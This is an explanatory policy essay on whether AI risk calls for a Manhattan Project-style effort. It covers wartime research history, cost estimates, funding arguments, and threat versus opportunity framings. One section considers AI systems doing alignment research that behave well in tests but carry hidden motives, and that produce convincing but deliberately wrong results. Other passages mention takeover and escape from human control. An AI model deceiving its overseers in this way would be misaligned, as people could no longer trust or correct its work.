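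American policy has taken up parts of Hammond's plan for other purposes. The Genesis Mission is a research platform under the department he suggested, but it aims to speed up science. The government's reviews of new models before release resemble his disclosure rules. Companies still train the most advanced models themselves and are not required to pool their alignment research.

### Can a project "solve" alignment?

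In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), published in the journal *Mind & Language*, the philosophers Friederich and Dung question the goal of such a project. They argue that people who talk about "solving the alignment problem" often make five assumptions, any of which may be false:

- Alignment is binary, so an AI system either has it or lacks it.
- It is a natural kind, a category that exists in the world, like a chemical element, and not just a label for a mixed collection of things.
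- It is mainly a technical and scientific problem.
- People can realistically achieve it.
- It is clearly operationalisable, meaning that researchers can say what they would measure to find out whether they had succeeded.

The atomic bomb satisfied all five fairly well, and a single test settled whether it worked.

Alignment looks different on most of these points. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but expresses great worry about future ones. If that is right, alignment comes in degrees, and success with this year's models may not carry over to the next. A defender of the project could point out that regulators set a standard for aircraft safety, which also comes in degrees, though aircraft designers know much more about how their next product will behave than AI developers do.

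The weakest assumption is probably that alignment is mainly a technical problem. Researchers can measure whether a model follows instructions, but they can't determine by measurement whose instructions it should follow. In a separate manuscript, *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung argues that value judgements strongly influence the field, that researchers handle them badly, and that the public should help scrutinise them. A secret project modelled on wartime programmes would make this scrutiny very difficult.

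In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) makes the much stronger claim that alignment cannot be solved wherever it can be defined concretely, and that where it looks solvable, solving it would not necessarily prevent harm. People and AI systems affect one another, so dangers can emerge from their interactions even if each system passes its own test. A government can take this last point seriously without accepting that alignment is impossible, but it would then have to study groups of AI agents as well as single models.

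Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines the goal more precisely. Its conditions for success include avoiding a bad form of AI takeover, building the dangerous kind of superintelligent agents, and being able to get a significant portion of superintelligence's benefits from some of them. This answers the complaint that nobody can say what a solution would be, though "bad" and "significant" are open to dispute. It also means that alignment isn't solved until someone has built superintelligence, so a project with that goal would have to build the thing it was meant to make safe.

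Friederich and Dung worry that the Manhattan Project framing may bias public debate and decisions towards developing and deploying AI faster than is responsible. If a solution seems to be on its way, companies have less reason to slow down, and an announcement that alignment had been solved would sound like permission to go ahead. Rosenblatt's column illustrates the temptation to rush, since he presents solving alignment as the way to "lasting technological dominance".

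The best reply is that a government can fund alignment research on a huge scale without promising to solve alignment. Hammond wanted to learn how dangerous models behave, and he thought the findings might justify shutting development down. He did not think that a laboratory could perfect a superintelligence. Dung also supports safety work. In the paper on the triple risk of an AI race, he and his co-authors want the United States to give it priority, both alone and with other countries. Friederich and Dung's objection therefore applies most strongly to projects with a defined endpoint, such as Salon's billion-dollar prize for a complete solution. A programme without an endpoint loses some political appeal, however, because wartime projects attract support partly by promising to end.

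### What the wartime research agency achieved

The OSRD, Vannevar Bush's research agency, is a closer wartime model for a programme with many aims. The economists Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, call it "many moonshots, pursued all at once". The agency spent $536 million, more than $9 billion in today's money, on over 2,500 contracts. Gross and Sampat's case studies show how much the results varied.

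| Programme | Starting point | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Basic science known, equipment too primitive | One large laboratory, working closely with manufacturers | Over 100 radar systems |
| Atomic fission | Fission discovered, no proven way to make bomb material | Five methods in parallel | Handed to the Army in 1943, bomb in 1945 |
| Natural penicillin | Drug known, but very hard to produce in quantity | Companies, a government laboratory and hospitals | Enough for Allied troops and civilians |
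| Synthetic penicillin | Molecular structure unknown | Contracts with companies and universities | Failed during the war |
| Malaria | Existing drugs scarce or unpleasant | Tests of over 14,000 compounds | Soldiers used an existing drug, and the best new one came too late |

The programmes to produce natural penicillin and to synthesise it were equally urgent and involved many of the same people. Companies made about 40 million units of natural penicillin a month in 1942 and nearly 650 billion a month by June 1945. The chemists trying to synthesise the drug had promised results within months, but they first had to work out its structure, and the agency closed their programme once the natural product was plentiful. Their work may also have slowed natural production, since companies reportedly hesitated to build plants that a synthetic drug would make obsolete.

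James Conant, one of Bush's deputies, concluded that the time for basic research is before a crisis, because in wartime scientists had to use the knowledge they already had. This suggests that a crash programme could do a lot for the parts of AI safety that already have workable methods, such as testing models for known kinds of bad behaviour, but much less for questions that still lack a theory.

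The forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI* puts alignment in the second group. Its author doubts that even 40 of the best AI scientists, with ample money, could solve the problem in a few years, because they would have neither a shared understanding of it nor a roadmap. One commenter contrasts this with the uranium bomb, where physicists mainly needed to know how much uranium-235 a bomb required and how much their plants could separate each year. They could calculate the time to completion from those two numbers, whereas alignment researchers have no comparable figures to work from. The author would first fund work that clarifies the danger and narrows the choice of approaches, so that a later project has something to scale up.

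Gross and Sampat attribute much of the OSRD's success to its organisation. Officials could review a project within a week, and scientists often started before they had signed a contract. Contracts were short, with an understanding that good work would continue, and they specified the problem but not the method. The military helped to choose the problems and was waiting to use the results. An alignment programme would have a less reliable customer, because AI companies could ignore a safety method that made their products slower or more expensive. Gross and Sampat's *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (2023) describes a similar limit to using the OSRD model for covid or climate change, where much depends on private firms and individuals.

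Even in wartime, Bush could not order companies to cooperate. Several refused to sign contracts that let the government decide who owned their inventions, so the agency gave way and offered many contractors the first right to patents, while keeping a free licence for military use. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (2021), also by Gross and Sampat, treats patent policy as one of four main trade-offs in crisis research. Hammond would compel AI companies to collaborate, but he would face the same problem, because the companies know the most about the models and have the most to lose by sharing that knowledge.

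The case studies are weaker evidence about whether the OSRD's methods caused its successes. Gross and Sampat rely partly on accounts from the agency's own leaders, who wanted it remembered well, and nobody can observe how the war would have gone without it. Their *America, Jump-started* (2023), which uses data on all the inventions the agency funded, finds that the money created clusters of technology companies, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s, and permanently shifted American innovation towards the technologies the agency had supported. A large public programme can therefore redirect research for decades, which is encouraging for a neglected field. This does not show that such a programme can solve a particular problem by a deadline.

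The programme could also be too narrow. Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for covid vaccines, largely succeeded, but Gross and Sampat point out that there was no comparable programme for treatments, tests or safety in schools. A government that put all its effort into aligning individual models could similarly neglect security, monitoring and the behaviour of many AI systems together.

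### Recruiting scientists, or buying them as computing power

More money for safety will not help much if too few people can use it. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counted about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team when the company had around 400 staff, and attributed this more to a shortage of great researchers than to an unwillingness to hire them. Boyd Kane's post *AI Safety has a scaling problem* finds that fellowships turn away more than 95% of qualified applicants because there are not enough mentors.

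*Industrializing a small field* proposes solving this as Bush did, by recruiting established scientists along with their research groups. Its example is a method from cryptography for dealing with "covert adversaries", who cheat only if they are unlikely to get caught. Researchers who want to verify AI agreements have adopted the idea, but the essay reports finding no sign that any safety funder had approached Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who developed it. The UK's Alignment Project does fund cryptographers, though only one of those grants is explicitly for verification.

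The advice is sensible, and one senior scientist could also supervise many of the applicants whom the fellowships reject. But the history is more mixed than the essay implies. Bush's weapons divisions used a survey of laboratories to seek out contractors, while his medical committee mostly waited for proposals and sent them to expert reviewers, much as grant-makers do now. The committee approached scientists directly when it lacked a proposal on an important problem. Bush also had advantages that no AI funder has. By October 1941 the agency's research had involved 78% of the country's top physicists, and after Pearl Harbor nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in the armed forces.

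AI systems that do alignment research could make the shortage of researchers less important. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses this idea as "AI for AI safety", in which one generation of AI helps make the next one safe. Such systems would greatly strengthen the case for a crash programme, because a government cannot train thousands of senior scientists in a year, but it can buy computing power and run thousands of copies of a capable model. Those copies might also help find the missing roadmap by trying many approaches that human researchers have no time for.

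For this to work, people must be able to trust the results. The essay considers the worry that training gives AI systems a tangle of strange motives that produce good behaviour in tests and catastrophic behaviour later. Such a model could produce alignment research that looked convincing but was wrong, perhaps deliberately. Human experts can check some of the work by experiment. For example, they can test a deception detector on a model trained to deceive. They would find it much harder to check an argument that a system more intelligent than themselves will stay safe. Automation would therefore shift the shortage from people who do research to people who can judge it. A government that accepts this reply should start training those people and developing ways to check the research now, and keep enough computing power available for when the models are good enough to use.

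### When safety research speeds up AI

Those same models could also be used to make AI more capable, which is one of several ways a safety programme might bring the danger sooner. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. People trained in a public programme can move to companies. The OSRD trained a generation of researchers, and that training benefited American technology after the war.

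Rosenblatt regards this spillover as an advantage and claims that the best alignment research improves capabilities. If he is right, companies already have a commercial reason to pay for that research, so the case for funding it publicly is weakest. The case is stronger for work that no product needs, such as Hammond's models that are easier to understand but perform worse.

Some spillover into AI development may still be worth accepting, depending on how much the programme speeds up safety research and AI development. Suppose, for illustration, that safety research needs another 20 years at its present pace and that AI will become dangerous in five. A programme that makes safety research five times faster finishes it in four years. If the programme also speeds up AI development by 10%, the danger arrives after about four and a half years, roughly six months after the research is finished.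 With a 25% speedup, the danger arrives just as the research is finished, and with a 50% speedup it arrives eight months before.

The example assumes that alignment has an end point, which Friederich and Dung doubt. If it has none, a similar comparison applies to each new generation of models, whose safeguards need to be ready before release. A government could improve its chances by not publishing the most useful capability findings and stopping projects that mainly make models more powerful. It would have to do this before companies came to depend on the results.

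## How much would a wartime-scale response to AI risk cost?

A wartime-scale response to AI risk could cost the United States from about $14 billion to almost $13 trillion a year. The figure depends on which part of the war effort the government copied and how it converted 1940s dollars into today's.

### Converting the wartime figures

Adjusting for inflation shows what the same goods would cost at today's prices, while taking the same share of GDP shows how much of the country's output the effort would use. US GDP was $31.82 trillion at an annual rate in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Total, Transactions*. The last column below uses that figure.

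| Wartime effort | Adjusted for inflation | Same share of today's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Bush's research agency (OSRD), whole war | Over $9 billion | About $75 billion |
| Manhattan Project, total | About $30 billion | About $280 billion |
| Manhattan Project, peak year | About $14 billion | About $127 billion |
| All US defence spending, 1945 | About $1.4 trillion | About $12.7 trillion |

The last two rows are 0.4% and 40% of $31.82 trillion. They would be $120 billion and $12 trillion if GDP were rounded to $30 trillion, and $131 billion and $13.1 trillion under the International Monetary Fund's projection of $32.64 trillion for the whole of 2026, reported in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). The project's total cost of $2 billion was about 0.9% of GDP in 1946, and the same share today is $280 billion, spread over several years.

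The two columns differ by a factor of about nine because the economy has grown much faster than prices. GDP in dollars is 140 times what it was in 1946, while the inflation adjustment multiplies wartime prices by about 15. The inflation figures are approximate. Hammond estimated that the whole Manhattan Project cost $24 billion, while Martin and Halina estimated $30 billion.

Neither conversion estimates what an AI safety programme would need. Inflation-adjusted figures are too low for a programme that spends mostly on salaries, because wages have risen faster than prices. Share of GDP is a better measure of economic sacrifice, but the $127 billion a year it gives is based on the Manhattan Project, which spent most of its money building factories. The OSRD, which paid mainly for research, cost much less.

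### What the money would buy in computing power

In July 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a national project to build AI could gather enough computing power for a single training run of 2×10²⁹ operations (basic calculations, such as multiplications) by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4, and Epoch AI thought it would put AI development about two years ahead of schedule.

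The analysts reached the figure in two ways. The first was based on spending $244 billion a year for three years, which matches the Apollo programme's peak share of GDP (0.8%) rather than the Manhattan Project's (0.4%). They set aside a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware, and assumed that each dollar would buy 30% more computing power every year and that the chips would run for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed. These assumptions do give their result of 1.2×10²⁹ operations, but that is closer to 6,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 than to the 10,000 times they state. Using the Manhattan Project's share would halve the result to about 6×10²⁸ operations, just under 3,000 times GPT-4.

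The second method was to estimate how many chips American companies would own anyway if Nvidia's sales kept growing. Together, these chips would be equivalent to about 27 million of Nvidia's H100s and could perform about 3×10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Under this method, the government would gain its advantage more by taking over chips that companies had already bought than by spending new money. Epoch AI estimated that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power.

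OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so there is a lot to consolidate. But the rest was already in use, and demand for running AI models appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power. A government that took over those chips would be taking them from businesses and the public, and the $244 billion does not include that cost.

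Electricity would be cheap by comparison. The 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Building gas-fired plants to supply it might cost about $8 billion, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first.

Extra money cannot easily shorten construction times. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Data centres that need more than one gigawatt usually take several years, and Meta's Hyperion site has a lead time of four to five years. The estimate for 2027 also left out the smaller test runs that developers need before a very large one. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. No such project has begun, so the date would now be later, but the calculation still gives a fair idea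 of what the money could buy.

### What companies and governments spend now

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. The $725 billion equals 2.3% of US GDP, more than five times the Manhattan Project's peak share. However, the comparison overstates the companies' effort on AI, because the spending is worldwide and much of it goes to data centres that also run ordinary cloud services.

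Spending on safety is so much smaller that the sources of uncertainty hardly affect the comparison.

| Spending | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest technology companies | About $725 billion in 2026 | Capital spending worldwide, mostly data centres |
| AI safety funding | $0.1–0.2 billion a year | Worldwide, from a 2023 overview |
| UK AI Security Institute | £100 million at its start in 2023 | Testing and research, over more than one year |
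| US AI Safety Institute | About $10 million | Testing and standards, 2024 budget |
| UK Alignment Project | £15 million at launch | Research grants, not an annual budget |

The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The worldwide estimate is old, and AI companies rarely publish what they spend on their own safety researchers, so the total is probably higher now. Adding the other rows to the worldwide estimate would count some money twice.

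If the worldwide estimate of annual AI safety funding is even roughly right, a small fraction of the Manhattan Project's spending would transform the field. The project's spending in its peak year would be $127 billion at the same share of today's GDP. One per cent of that is $1.3 billion, at least six times the estimated annual funding for AI safety, and the full amount is at least 600 times that funding.

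### The Belief-Consistency Letter

*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers signed only by its author, Lee, argues that officials can't defend the current amount of AI safety funding by appealing to their beliefs about the danger. It compares a US military budget of $800 billion with AI safety funding of $0.1 billion, and concludes that anyone who accepts this 8,000-to-one ratio must also believe that AI is 8,000 times less dangerous than military threats.

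To turn this into a probability, Lee assumes that the military danger to a powerful country is at most equivalent to an 8% chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. Dividing that by 8,000 gives 0.001% for AI. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are far higher. In a forecasting tournament held before ChatGPT's release, the median was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. The figure from a public survey was 5%.

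An official could reply that the experts are wrong. Lee answers with a rule of probability, that a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold after learning more, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose an official puts the risk at 0.001% but admits a one-in-1,000 chance that further study would raise that estimate to 2%. That possibility alone adds 0.002% to the average, twice the official's estimate. To hold the 0.001% estimate consistently, the official must be at least 99.95% sure of never accepting the experts' view.

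The 8,000-to-one ratio compares American government spending with worldwide funding from all sources, so it understates the letter's case. Using only the US institute's $10 million in place of the worldwide figure would make the ratio 80,000 to one.

Inferring beliefs about risk from budgets is more doubtful. One commenter objected that spending 8,000 times more on the military implies only a belief that military spending is 8,000 times more helpful. In a footnote, Lee addresses this by assuming that a given percentage increase in either budget would reduce the corresponding risk by a similar percentage.

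The inference depends on that assumption. Let *R* be a risk, *s* the money spent on it, and *e* the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last dollar spent then removes *eR/s* of risk. To minimise the total risk, a government would move money between the two budgets until *eR/s* was the same for both, so each budget would be proportional to *eR*. If *e* is also the same for both, the budgets should be proportional to the risks, as the letter claims.

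The table shows the AI safety budget that this rule implies, keeping the letter's figures of $800 billion and 8% for the military. Each column uses a different assumption about how effective the spending is.

| Chance of AI catastrophe | Money works as well as military spending | Ten times less well | 100 times less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 2% | $200 billion | $20 billion | $2 billion |
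| 5% | $500 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| 12% | $1.2 trillion | $120 billion | $12 billion |

With a 2% risk, the letter's figure of $0.1 billion is right only if spending on AI risk is 1/2,000 as effective as spending on defence. The amounts in the table range from the present level of funding to more than the whole US military budget, depending on this relative effectiveness, which nobody has measured. The letter therefore makes a fairly strong case that governments should spend more, but a much weaker one for any particular amount.

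The military budget is also a poor standard. If the two budgets don't match, a government could fix that by cutting defence, an option the letter leaves out. The same commenter pointed out that defence spending also rewards constituents and preserves the status quo, so politicians may support it for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. And the 8% is a guess about the danger that remains after the country has spent $800 billion, so it is weak evidence of how much danger the spending prevents.

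Whether a programme is worth its cost can also be calculated directly, without comparing it with defence spending. Suppose the government values each life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use. A catastrophe that killed one American in ten, or about 34 million people, would then be a loss of $340 trillion. A programme of $127 billion a year would cost $508 billion over four years, and would be worth that if it cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.15 percentage points, for example from 2% to 1.85%. A programme of $1.3 billion a year would need only a hundredth of that reduction. Either could be justified, and the choice between them depends on what the additional money would achieve.

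### Can money reduce the risk?

Another commenter told Lee, "It is not clear to me how to buy AI safety." Lee admitted not knowing what governments should buy either, but described an imaginary country whose enemies build drone swarms that easily destroy its tanks and ships. Its experts disagree about how to respond, and every defence they test fails. Lee argued that the country would surely not cut its military budget, so not knowing the solution is no reason to spend little on AI safety. The commenter was not persuaded and replied that "concrete plans translate into a budget".

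Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different amounts of spending. A country with no defence against drones should pay for many small experiments, but it would be foolish to order 10,000 units of a weapon that had failed every test. The Manhattan Project likewise started with cheap research and built expensive factories later. Uncertainty about alignment is a good reason to fund a wide range of research, but not to start by spending $127 billion a year.

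Lee also argues that uncertainty can't reduce the value of spending very much. If there is a 50% chance that more money works as well as it does for the military, and a 50% chance that it achieves nothing, it is still half as effective on average as military spending. This is correct if the worst outcome is that the money is wasted, but some people think safety funding speeds up AI development. If the funding were as likely to raise the risk by 10% as to lower it by 10%, the expected benefit would be zero.

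The letter's supporting notes address this worry by supposing that the campaign added $1 billion to safety research and, by accident, another $1 billion to AI development. Safety funding would grow to at least six times its present size, while development funding, already $200 billion to $600 billion, would grow by at most 0.5%. The calculation is reassuring about money but less so about ideas, which can be worth far more than they cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that alignment researchers helped to develop, cost far less than a data centre and did a great deal to make chatbots commercially useful.

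Research money may not reduce some of the danger at all. If a company releases a model early because it fears losing customers, another university grant does not remove that fear. Nor does it reassure a government that suspects a rival of racing. Money can help in a limited way by paying for inspectors or for technology to verify an agreement, but governments still have to reach that agreement.

### How fast the field could grow

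Fellowships in AI safety already turn away most qualified applicants for lack of mentors, so a sudden increase in funding would soon run into a shortage of people. At a rough $500,000 a year per researcher, including computing power, $200 million would pay for 400 researchers, $1.3 billion for 2,600, and $127 billion for 254,000, about twice the Manhattan Project's peak workforce.

If each researcher trained one newcomer every two years, the field would double in that time. It would then take between five and six years to reach 2,600 people and almost 19 to reach 254,000. Recruiting established scientists from other subjects, as Bush did, would considerably shorten the time needed to reach 2,600 but would hardly help in reaching 254,000, because there are not enough suitable scientists.

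A programme could absorb more money by buying computing power, especially if AI systems can do useful alignment research. Its pace would then depend on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres, and the government would be bidding against companies with $725 billion to spend. Much of a rushed budget would go on paying more for the same chips and researchers.

In its first few years, a safety programme could probably not spend more than a few billion dollars a year well. That would still be a huge expansion of the field, though as a share of GDP it would be well under a tenth of the Manhattan Project's peak spending. A government could commit larger sums in advance and release them as the number of researchers grew or as some method proved worth scaling up.

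### Costs that do not appear in a budget

Regulation and pauses cost the government little, since it only has to pay inspectors and enforce the rules. The companies, their investors and their customers bear most of the cost, which could be large in late 2026. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) attributes the figure to an upward revision to consumer spending and business investment, mostly related to AI. Spending on equipment grew at a rate of 21.8%.

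If a pause cut growth by one percentage point for a year, output would be about $320 billion lower than without it, and would stay lower until the economy caught up. That loss is two and a half times the peak-year cost of a new Manhattan Project, although the pause's official budget might be a few hundred million dollars.

The real loss could be smaller. Strong demand was pushing up prices in the autumn of 2026, so other industries would have taken on some of the workers and materials that AI companies no longer needed. The loss could also be larger, because share prices depend heavily on AI. According to Khaleej Times, household wealth had supported consumer spending until an AI-led fall in the stock market. A pause would probably make such a fall worse.

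A government might compensate people and businesses for their losses. Lee suggests keeping a reserve for a sudden shutdown, to support people who lose their jobs and buy out businesses that rely on AI. Much of the hidden cost would then become public spending. During covid, Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP, which would be about $3.2 trillion today, and most of it went to households, businesses and local governments rather than to vaccine research. An emergency halt to AI could have a similar budget, with payments for lost income far exceeding government spending on alignment.

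## Is AI better treated as an opportunity to be handled well?

The wartime comparison mostly leaves out the benefits of AI, which include more than the growth a country would give up by pausing it. People who use the opportunity framing start from the idea that advanced AI could make everyone much healthier and richer if people handle it well. But they disagree about what handling it badly would mean. Some worry mainly that governments will regulate too much or invest too little, while others worry that a disaster will destroy the benefits before anyone can enjoy them.

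### Opportunity in place of risk

In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, a speech from February 2025, the US vice-president told other governments, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." He compared AI with the steam engine and said that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He wanted power plants and chip factories, and he warned foreign governments against tightening their rules on American technology companies. He said safety concerns do not all "go out the window", but the protections he promised were mostly against other countries, such as preventing the theft of American chips and models, and he did not discuss losing control of AI.

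A month earlier, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), written by the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford. He called investment in AI an "asymmetric bet". Britain would still gain from using existing systems and from better infrastructure and skills if progress slowed, he argued, but if it continued, others would make the decisions about the future of a country with no stake in advanced AI. Clifford recommended expanding publicly owned AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030 and speeding up planning approval for data centres.

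Clifford's bet leaves out the case in which AI progress continues and causes a disaster. That omission matters less for Britain than it would for the United States, because a few more British data centres would hardly change the chance of a global catastrophe. Clifford counted Britain's AI Safety Institute among the strengths that made his plan credible, so he saw safety work as helping growth.

In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, complained in August 2026 that many AI developers' discussion of the technology is "so filled with doom". He wants everyone to have superintelligence, with "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He accepts that there are risks, and *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that he lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, lost jobs, government surveillance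 and AI systems that escape human control. His main remedy for a dominant superintelligence is to keep several competing ones.

Competition might stop one company or government from dominating the rest, but it would do much less to stop one person from using a widely available model to make a pathogen. Zuckerberg wants companies and governments to fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure together without delaying new models. According to AFP's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026), he prefers this to "a rigid process and review timeline". AFP also points out that flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic.

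### Benefits that depend on managing the risk

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written at length about AI's benefits, including advances in medicine and economic development. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he turned to what might prevent those benefits. He believes humanity first has to get through a dangerous period, with "a hugely better world on the other side". He worries about AI systems with harmful goals, terrorists, dictators, mass unemployment and the side effects of very rapid change. He regrets that "AI opportunity, not AI risk, is driving many political decisions", because he thinks real danger is considerably closer than it was in 2023.

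Vance largely sees safety measures as reducing AI's benefits. Amodei agrees that bad regulation can destroy economic value, but he expects some regulation to be necessary to get the benefits at all. In January he supported "limited rules while we learn whether or not there is evidence" for stronger ones, which in practice meant laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results.

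In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the benefits depend on even more conditions. They expect AI to speed up research enough to compress perhaps a century of technological progress into a few years. Governments would then face "grand challenges", including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled dictatorship and the moral status of digital minds, along with chances to improve living standards and collective decision-making. They conclude that governments should prepare for many of these challenges now, and that aligning AI systems would not be enough.

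Zuckerberg does not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future", which is a good question for Amodei. The usual answer is that somebody else would build it anyway, and that brings back the argument for a race. Waiting for evidence is also risky if the first clear evidence is the disaster itself. Amodei's own position changed quickly, and by June 2026 he wanted binding rules and feared that governments' early actions were at least a year behind the technology. His approach had worked in that he changed his mind when the evidence changed, but Congress would have to do the same, much faster than it usually does.

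### No enemy and no victory day

The Second World War could end with the enemy's surrender, and the Manhattan Project with a finished bomb. AI risk may have no comparable end point, because its dangers could come from a careless company, a terrorist, a government that uses AI against its own citizens, a system that nobody controls, or many small changes that no single person chose. A government that dealt with one of these dangers could still face the others.

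The AI researcher Stephen Casper argues on the forum LessWrong that safety will be a "neverending, unsexy struggle". He opens with Plutarch's remark that politics is unlike a military campaign, which ends once it reaches its goal. His main example is nuclear technology, where engineers have almost solved the technical problem because power stations and bombs reliably do what their users want. People still live in danger of nuclear war because the remaining problem is political. He wants governments to build up their own expertise, make companies more open and accountable, and prepare for disasters.

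Another forum post, *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake*, compares alignment to running an economy. Central banks keep adjusting their policies, and no country is immune to recessions even after centuries of economic theory, but people don't consider this a failure to win.

Success with AI would similarly mean that people obtain its benefits, share them and keep the technology under human control, for as long as they use it. None of these guarantees the others. A country could have fast growth and good alignment research, for example, and still fail to share the gains. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects that powerful AI could bring very fast growth together with extreme inequality, so that governments would struggle more to spread the gains than to produce them. He suggests insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, and income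 support if the demand for labour falls permanently.

Some of Casper's readers reply that the struggle does have an end. One expects people to hand over much of their decision-making to more intelligent successors within a few decades. On this view, today's institutional problems will soon be obsolete, and the important question, whether the handover goes well, is largely technical. Casper answers that he does not expect human institutions to lose control or a small group to take over the world, and that people can use such predictions to justify harmful actions.

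Both framings could be partly right. Safety may need permanent institutions, and some mistakes made before a particular date may still be impossible to correct. A government can fix a badly designed tax later, but it may not be able to reverse a loss of control of AI. The word "opportunity" can obscure such a deadline, because people usually assume they can take a missed opportunity later.

A government that treats AI as an opportunity can still act quickly on some things. Clifford wanted a long-term computing plan within six months, and the minister who commissioned his report wrote that there was "no time to waste". The danger is that a government will move faster on building than on safeguards. AFP reports that the Trump administration missed its own 1 August deadline for announcing details of its voluntary model reviews. Officials miss deadlines for many reasons, so this is only weak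 evidence that enthusiasm for AI caused the delay.

### Exceptional effort and ordinary policy

Whether AI is a threat or an opportunity is a separate question from whether it needs an exceptional effort or ordinary policy, and all four combinations of answers exist. People often merge the two questions, assuming that a threat calls for mobilisation and that an opportunity can be left to markets and regulators.

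| | Exceptional effort | Ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a threat | Hammond's Manhattan Project for AI safety | Mandatory safety tests before a company releases a powerful model |
| AI as an opportunity | The Genesis Mission, to speed up science | Faster approval of drugs that AI helps to discover |

The Genesis Mission and Britain's plan are both mobilisations to pursue an opportunity, though the Genesis Mission is small by wartime standards. The UK government (2025) announced that the prime minister was putting "the full weight of Whitehall" behind the AI industry and had accepted all 50 of Clifford's recommendations.

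Both examples of ordinary policy come from Amodei's June essay, which calls for safety tests for AI models and faster medical regulation. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to pass through American or European regulation, and he fears AI will produce more good candidates than the system can handle. He suggests that regulators decide now what evidence would convince them to accept AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests. This reform needs no emergency powers and could bring the benefits of AI sooner without making the most dangerous models more powerful.

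Keeping the two questions apart makes it harder to win an argument just by calling AI a threat or an opportunity. Someone who persuades Congress to accept either label still has to show that existing agencies cannot deal with the threat, or that companies will not seize the opportunity without public money.

### Does the description change what a safeguard is worth?

Suppose a good outcome from AI is worth 1,000 points more to a country than a disaster, and a rule requiring safety tests would cut the chance of disaster from 5% to 4%. An official who sees AI as a threat measures from the good outcome, so a disaster is a loss of 1,000 points and the rule reduces the expected loss from 50 points to 40. An official who sees AI as an opportunity measures from the disaster, so the good outcome is a gain of 1,000 points and the rule raises the expected gain from 950 points to 960. Both officials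 find that the rule is worth 10 points.

If a good outcome has value *G*, a disaster has value *B*, and a rule cuts the chance of disaster by *r*, the rule is worth *r*(*G* − *B*). Calling AI an opportunity instead of a threat moves the zero point of the scale, which shifts *G* and *B* by the same amount. The difference between them stays the same, and so does the value of the rule, though people may still react differently to losses and gains.

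The officials can disagree if they also have different estimates of what it costs to delay AI while companies run the tests.

| Official's view of AI | Expected value without the rule | Expected value with the rule | Estimated cost of delay | Net value of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | −50 | −40 | 2 | +8 |
| Opportunity | 950 | 960 | 15 | −5 |

If the officials swapped their estimates of how harmful delay would be, they would swap their conclusions too. People who argue about whether to call AI a threat or an opportunity are therefore often disagreeing about delay, and it would be more useful for them to discuss that openly.

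If AI's benefits are larger, both delay and disaster would sacrifice more. Suppose AI would bring a benefit of *b* a year over the next *T* years, and that a disaster would wipe out all of it. A delay of *d* years forgoes roughly *db*, while cutting the chance of disaster by *r* saves *rTb*. The delay is therefore worth accepting if *d* is less than *rT*, regardless of the size of *b*. With a cut of one percentage point and a period of 50 years, the country should accept a delay of up to six months. Counting the lives and wealth that a disaster would destroy would justify a longer delay.

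A delay could do much more harm if some of the benefits were lost permanently. Suppose the rule created a 2% chance that a rival would take a lasting lead, and that the country would then lose half of AI's benefits over the 50 years. The expected loss would be another six months' worth of benefits, which cancels everything the rule saves. This explains why Vance and Zuckerberg, who talk about opportunity, return so often to foreign competition. Zuckerberg warns that the United States could lose its lead over China if it slows down unnecessarily. His case against delay depends much more on how likely that is than on how good AI turns out to be.

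### AI as a normal technology

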